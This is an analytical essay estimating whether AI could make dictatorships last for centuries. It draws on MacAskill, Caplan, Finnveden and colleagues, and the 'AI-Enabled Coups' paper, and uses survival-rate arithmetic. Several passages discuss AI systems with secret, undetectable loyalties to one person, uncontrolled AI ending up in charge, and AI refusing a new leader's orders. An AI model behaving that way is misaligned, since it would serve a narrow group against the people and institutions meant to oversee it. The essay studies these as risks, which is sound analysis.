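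In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers two routes to "value lock-in". A power could take over and use AI to keep its values stable, or one culture could gradually outcompete the others and entrench itself. In a reply, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its values would not last forever. Even if he is right, a dictatorship could still last for many generations. Hanson also points out that MacAskill's remedy for the cultural route needs a central power strong enough to halt change for a while, which is close to what Caplan feared.

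In a newer estimate, published in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* in 2025, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, which means the standard deviation would fall by about 18%. The estimate covers human extinction and good values becoming permanent as well as dictatorship, so it is not a one-in-three chance of dictatorship. It also covers the other mechanisms he lists in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, such as space settlement and the first immortal beings. He is "not very confident" that those mechanisms will occur.

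*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about how a small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* summarizes its three main dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and a small group with exclusive access to AI that is good at strategy or cyber-warfare. MacAskill distinguishes this problem from existing autocracies using AI to entrench themselves and from autocracies becoming dominant after AGI. Nearly all the evidence from China, Russia and Iran is about existing autocracies entrenching themselves.

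The forecasters also disagree about what has to last. Caplan thinks totalitarianism in China ended soon after Mao's death, although the Communist Party has ruled since 1949. Data on regime failure would show one unbroken regime over those years. A party could therefore stay in power for centuries while its aims changed completely, which would not be the kind of lock-in Finnveden and his colleagues describe.

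### Evidence for the assumptions

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The state finds dissent early | Finnveden and colleagues, for serious threats | Facial recognition and smaller surges of unrest in China, 2014–2019 |
| Machines replace human enforcers | Finnveden and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues, for some coups | Slower police hiring in China |
| The regime solves succession | Caplan; Finnveden and colleagues | History, but almost nothing about AI |
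| No foreign rival can topple or discredit it | Caplan; Finnveden and colleagues | History only |
| The AI stays loyal | Finnveden and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues | None from studies of repression |

The assumption that AI can detect dissent early has the most evidence but may matter least. Caplan thinks a government can keep a country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. Finnveden and his colleagues see a need for surveillance, but mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. They think a regime defended by loyal machines could probably let people say what they liked, because unarmed critics could not threaten it. Whether AI helps with censorship therefore has little bearing on their forecast.

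They also estimate what total surveillance would cost. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's. At that price, a human-level AI watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average person's income. A hundredfold drop in price would reduce that to $880. They expect drops that large to be possible, and they don't think a regime would need to watch everyone so closely.

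There is less evidence on whether AI can replace the police and soldiers who enforce a government's orders. Slower police hiring in China is far from proof that a government could put down a large uprising after its soldiers had refused to.

No study of digital repression tests whether AI solves the problem of succession. The closest evidence is an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and his colleagues, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The gain is small presumably because most dictators lose power before old age becomes the problem. But if AI protected dictators from coups and revolts, more of them would die in office, and ageing would matter more. Sandberg's average is therefore a poor guide to how much longer a ruler as secure as Stalin or Mao would last without ageing.

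Evidence about foreign rivals comes from history. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after 12 years, although Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Caplan argues that a closed country could protect its elite from outside ideas for a few generations, but would then fall behind its neighbours economically and militarily. AGI might weaken this argument by letting a closed country innovate without foreign ideas. But its rivals would probably have AGI too, unless one country gained a lead that the others could not close. In a footnote, Caplan thinks modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

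Finnveden and his colleagues admit that, when they wrote, nobody had solved the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue its owner's goals. If nobody solves it and companies keep building more powerful systems, they expect AI that humans can't control to end up in charge. That could be a catastrophe, but it would not be lasting rule by a human dictator.

### How low the risk must be

If a regime has the same chance *h* of losing power every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. It has a 50% chance of falling within ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*) years, which is its median life.

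| Yearly risk of losing power | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 3.75%, a quarter lower | 18 years | 2.2% | Practically zero |
| 2.5%, half as high | 27 years | 8% | Practically zero |
| 0.69% | 100 years | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.069% | 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |

The 5% is a round number, somewhat above the 3.8% a year at which dictatorships fell between 2001 and 2017. Starting from 3.8% gives a median life of 18 years, so the choice of starting rate matters about as much as cutting the 5% by a quarter.

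Cutting the risk by a quarter more than triples the chance of lasting a century, but that chance remains tiny. The risk must fall to about a seventh of its original level for an even chance of lasting a century, and to about a seventieth for an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

No single cause of collapse is common enough that preventing it would produce such a reduction. From 2001 to 2017, elections ended about 43% of the dictatorships that fell, protests about 23% and coups about 9%. If AI had prevented all of these and nothing else had changed, the yearly risk of collapse would have dropped from 3.8% to about 0.95%. The median dictatorship would then have lasted about 73 years, and the chance of lasting a century would have been 38%.

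The table underestimates how long the most durable regimes last, because it assumes all dictatorships face the same risk of falling. Suppose half of them have a yearly risk of 8% and the other half 2%. The average at the start is still 5%, but 6.6% of them last a century, compared with 0.6% if they all faced a 5% risk. This is because the fragile regimes tend to fall sooner, so those that remain are mostly the stable ones.

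A regime may also become safer as it ages. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that a government could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries. If its yearly risk of losing power began at 5% and halved every ten years, it would have a 36% chance of lasting a century. Almost any regime that got that far would last indefinitely, because so little risk would remain. Lock-in therefore depends more on whether the risk keeps falling than on how much AI lowers it at first.

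### Why less protest does not mean equally longer rule

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. This estimate measures how strongly weather affects unrest, so it doesn't show that a regime's yearly risk of losing power also falls by a quarter, for example from 5% to 3.75%.

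The study did not show that total unrest fell by a quarter, and most local unrest in China does not threaten the national government. Even if AI did prevent a quarter of the collapses that protests cause, it would prevent only about 6% of all collapses, because protests cause about 23% of them. A dictatorship's yearly risk of collapse would fall from 5% to 4.7%, its median life would rise from 13.5 years to 14.4, and its chance of lasting a century would rise from 0.6% to 0.8%.

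Much of the remaining danger to a ruler comes from within the regime. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about twice as many dictatorships as protests did. Coup plotters are often people the cameras are supposed to protect, and they don't need to gather in public.

Insiders can also remove a leader without ending the regime. Other senior Communists peacefully ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet Union lasted another 27 years. It collapsed after its leaders chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks they could have avoided this by considering only hard-liners. Protest counts from 1984 would not have shown that the next leader would be a reformer.

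But protests can lead to coups. In Egypt in 2011, generals pushed Hosni Mubarak out after weeks of demonstrations. AI that prevented such demonstrations would remove one occasion for a coup, so the 6% could be too low. AI could also help a ruler spy on his generals.

### If today's effects continue

The case for extrapolating from today's evidence is that governments have used digital repression for more than two decades without any clear effect on how long they last. The earlier comparison of regimes before and after they increased their digital repression was consistent with a reduction of up to about 30% in their risk of losing power. Even a reduction that large would only lower a 5% annual risk to 3.5%, which gives a median life of about 19 years and a 3% chance of lasting a century. To produce lock-in, AI would have to reduce the risk far more than the older tools have.

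Opponents also adapt. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the state often has the advantage when a surveillance system is new, because such systems need money and central coordination. Citizens, they argue, then learn how the systems work and get digital tools of their own. If they are right, the risk to the regime would fall at first and then rise, whereas lock-in requires it to decline steadily.

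Earlier dictatorships that backed advanced technology did not last for centuries. Beraja and colleagues compare Chinese facial recognition with aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemistry in imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments supported industries that made them more powerful. The German Empire lasted 47 years and the Soviet Union 69, and neither fell because its engineers lacked skill.

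The same study gives a reason to expect larger effects in future. It describes a cycle in which police contracts lead to better AI, which strengthens the regime, which then buys more AI. If each round makes control more effective, effects measured before 2020 will understate later ones. But the study counted how many products companies released and did not test whether newer products suppressed protest better than older ones, so nobody has yet observed the whole cycle.

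Extrapolation from these studies also becomes unreliable if AI replaces the officials who now use it as a tool. Police who use facial recognition can still disobey orders, so a study of them can't show what would happen if AI did their jobs.

### If AI replaces soldiers and police

All dictators so far have needed many people to cooperate with them. If holding a capital during an uprising takes ten kinds of work and AI can do nine of them, the people who do the tenth can still bring down the government by refusing. Studies might therefore find that AI has little effect on whether regimes survive until it can do the tenth as well, and then the effect could be large. This is the main argument for expecting such a threshold.

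A regime's time in power could rise sharply even if its yearly risk of losing power fell smoothly. Cutting that risk from 5% to 4% adds about three and a half years to the median time in power, while the smaller cut from 1% to 0.5% adds about 69 years. If machines eliminated the risks from disloyal soldiers, police and officials one after another, most of the extra time in power would come from eliminating the last few.

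A similar threshold could exist in the economy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Rulers today usually need their citizens to work and pay taxes, which gives citizens some power because they can refuse. A ruler who owned machines that produced nearly everything could ignore a general strike. Oil already makes some governments less dependent on their citizens, but they still need soldiers.

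However, replacing soldiers with AI doesn't remove the danger from insiders. The methods in *AI-Enabled Coups* could also work against a dictator. A security chief who secretly made the army's AI loyal to himself could take power without recruiting any officers, whereas an ordinary plotter has to recruit people who might betray him. AI could therefore make dictatorship more common while making each dictator less secure, at least until one of them found a reliable way to check what his AI systems would do.

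A dictator would also still face foreign rivals. Suppose he eliminated every domestic threat but had a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing power in a war. His regime would have a median life of about 350 years, but only a 14% chance of lasting a thousand. Eliminating domestic threats could be enough for centuries of dictatorship in one country, but the longest-lasting regimes in these forecasts would also need something close to world domination. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* judges such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

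### Early signs

Several developments could help to distinguish the two possibilities before any regime has lasted a century:

| What to watch | Favours extrapolation | Favours a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and privileges of soldiers and police | Rulers keep buying their loyalty | Rulers cut them sharply and stay safe |
| Control of armed machines | Many officers have to cooperate | One leader can direct them alone |
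| The economy | The state still needs its citizens' work | Automated production pays for the state |
| Death of a leader | The successor can change course | AI systems enforce the old leader's rules |
| Foreign rivals | Several powers have similar AI | One power gains a lead that others can't close |

Cuts to military pay could be one of the earliest signs that a ruler no longer needs his soldiers, because he would have less reason to buy their loyalty. A government might also cut pay because it had run out of money, so the cuts would be stronger evidence if it was spending heavily on autonomous weapons at the same time. If rulers with the most advanced AI keep giving their generals houses and company shares, they probably still think they need those generals.

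Control of armed machines would be harder to observe. A law requiring several officers to approve an attack would be reassuring only if the software enforced it. A secret loyalty built into the software would not appear in any published rule, and outsiders might learn of it only when someone used it.

The death of a long-serving leader would be a more public test, and the one closest to Caplan's argument. Succession would still be a way out of dictatorship if the successor could release prisoners and disown the old leader, as Khrushchev did with Stalin, but not if AI systems that controlled the police and the army refused to carry out such orders.
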